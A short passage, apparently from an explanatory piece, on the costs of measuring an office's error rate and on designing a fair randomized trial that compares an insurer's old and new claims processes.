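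For a small office, the full test may cost more than it is worth. In one of Wang's simulations, continued measurement helped the office choose better reviewing arrangements and cut its error rate from 3.5% to 1.8%. But the measurements cost more than the improvement was worth in five of the six environments Wang tried.

A live trial also can't be repeated exactly, because the same storm won't hit the same customers twice. The insurer can randomly assign each new claim to the old or the new process, rather than comparing one month with another, so that both face the same weather and the same mix of customers. The two processes should have separate supervisors. If they shared one, too many recommendations from the agents could delay the clerk's claims and make the new process look better than it is.
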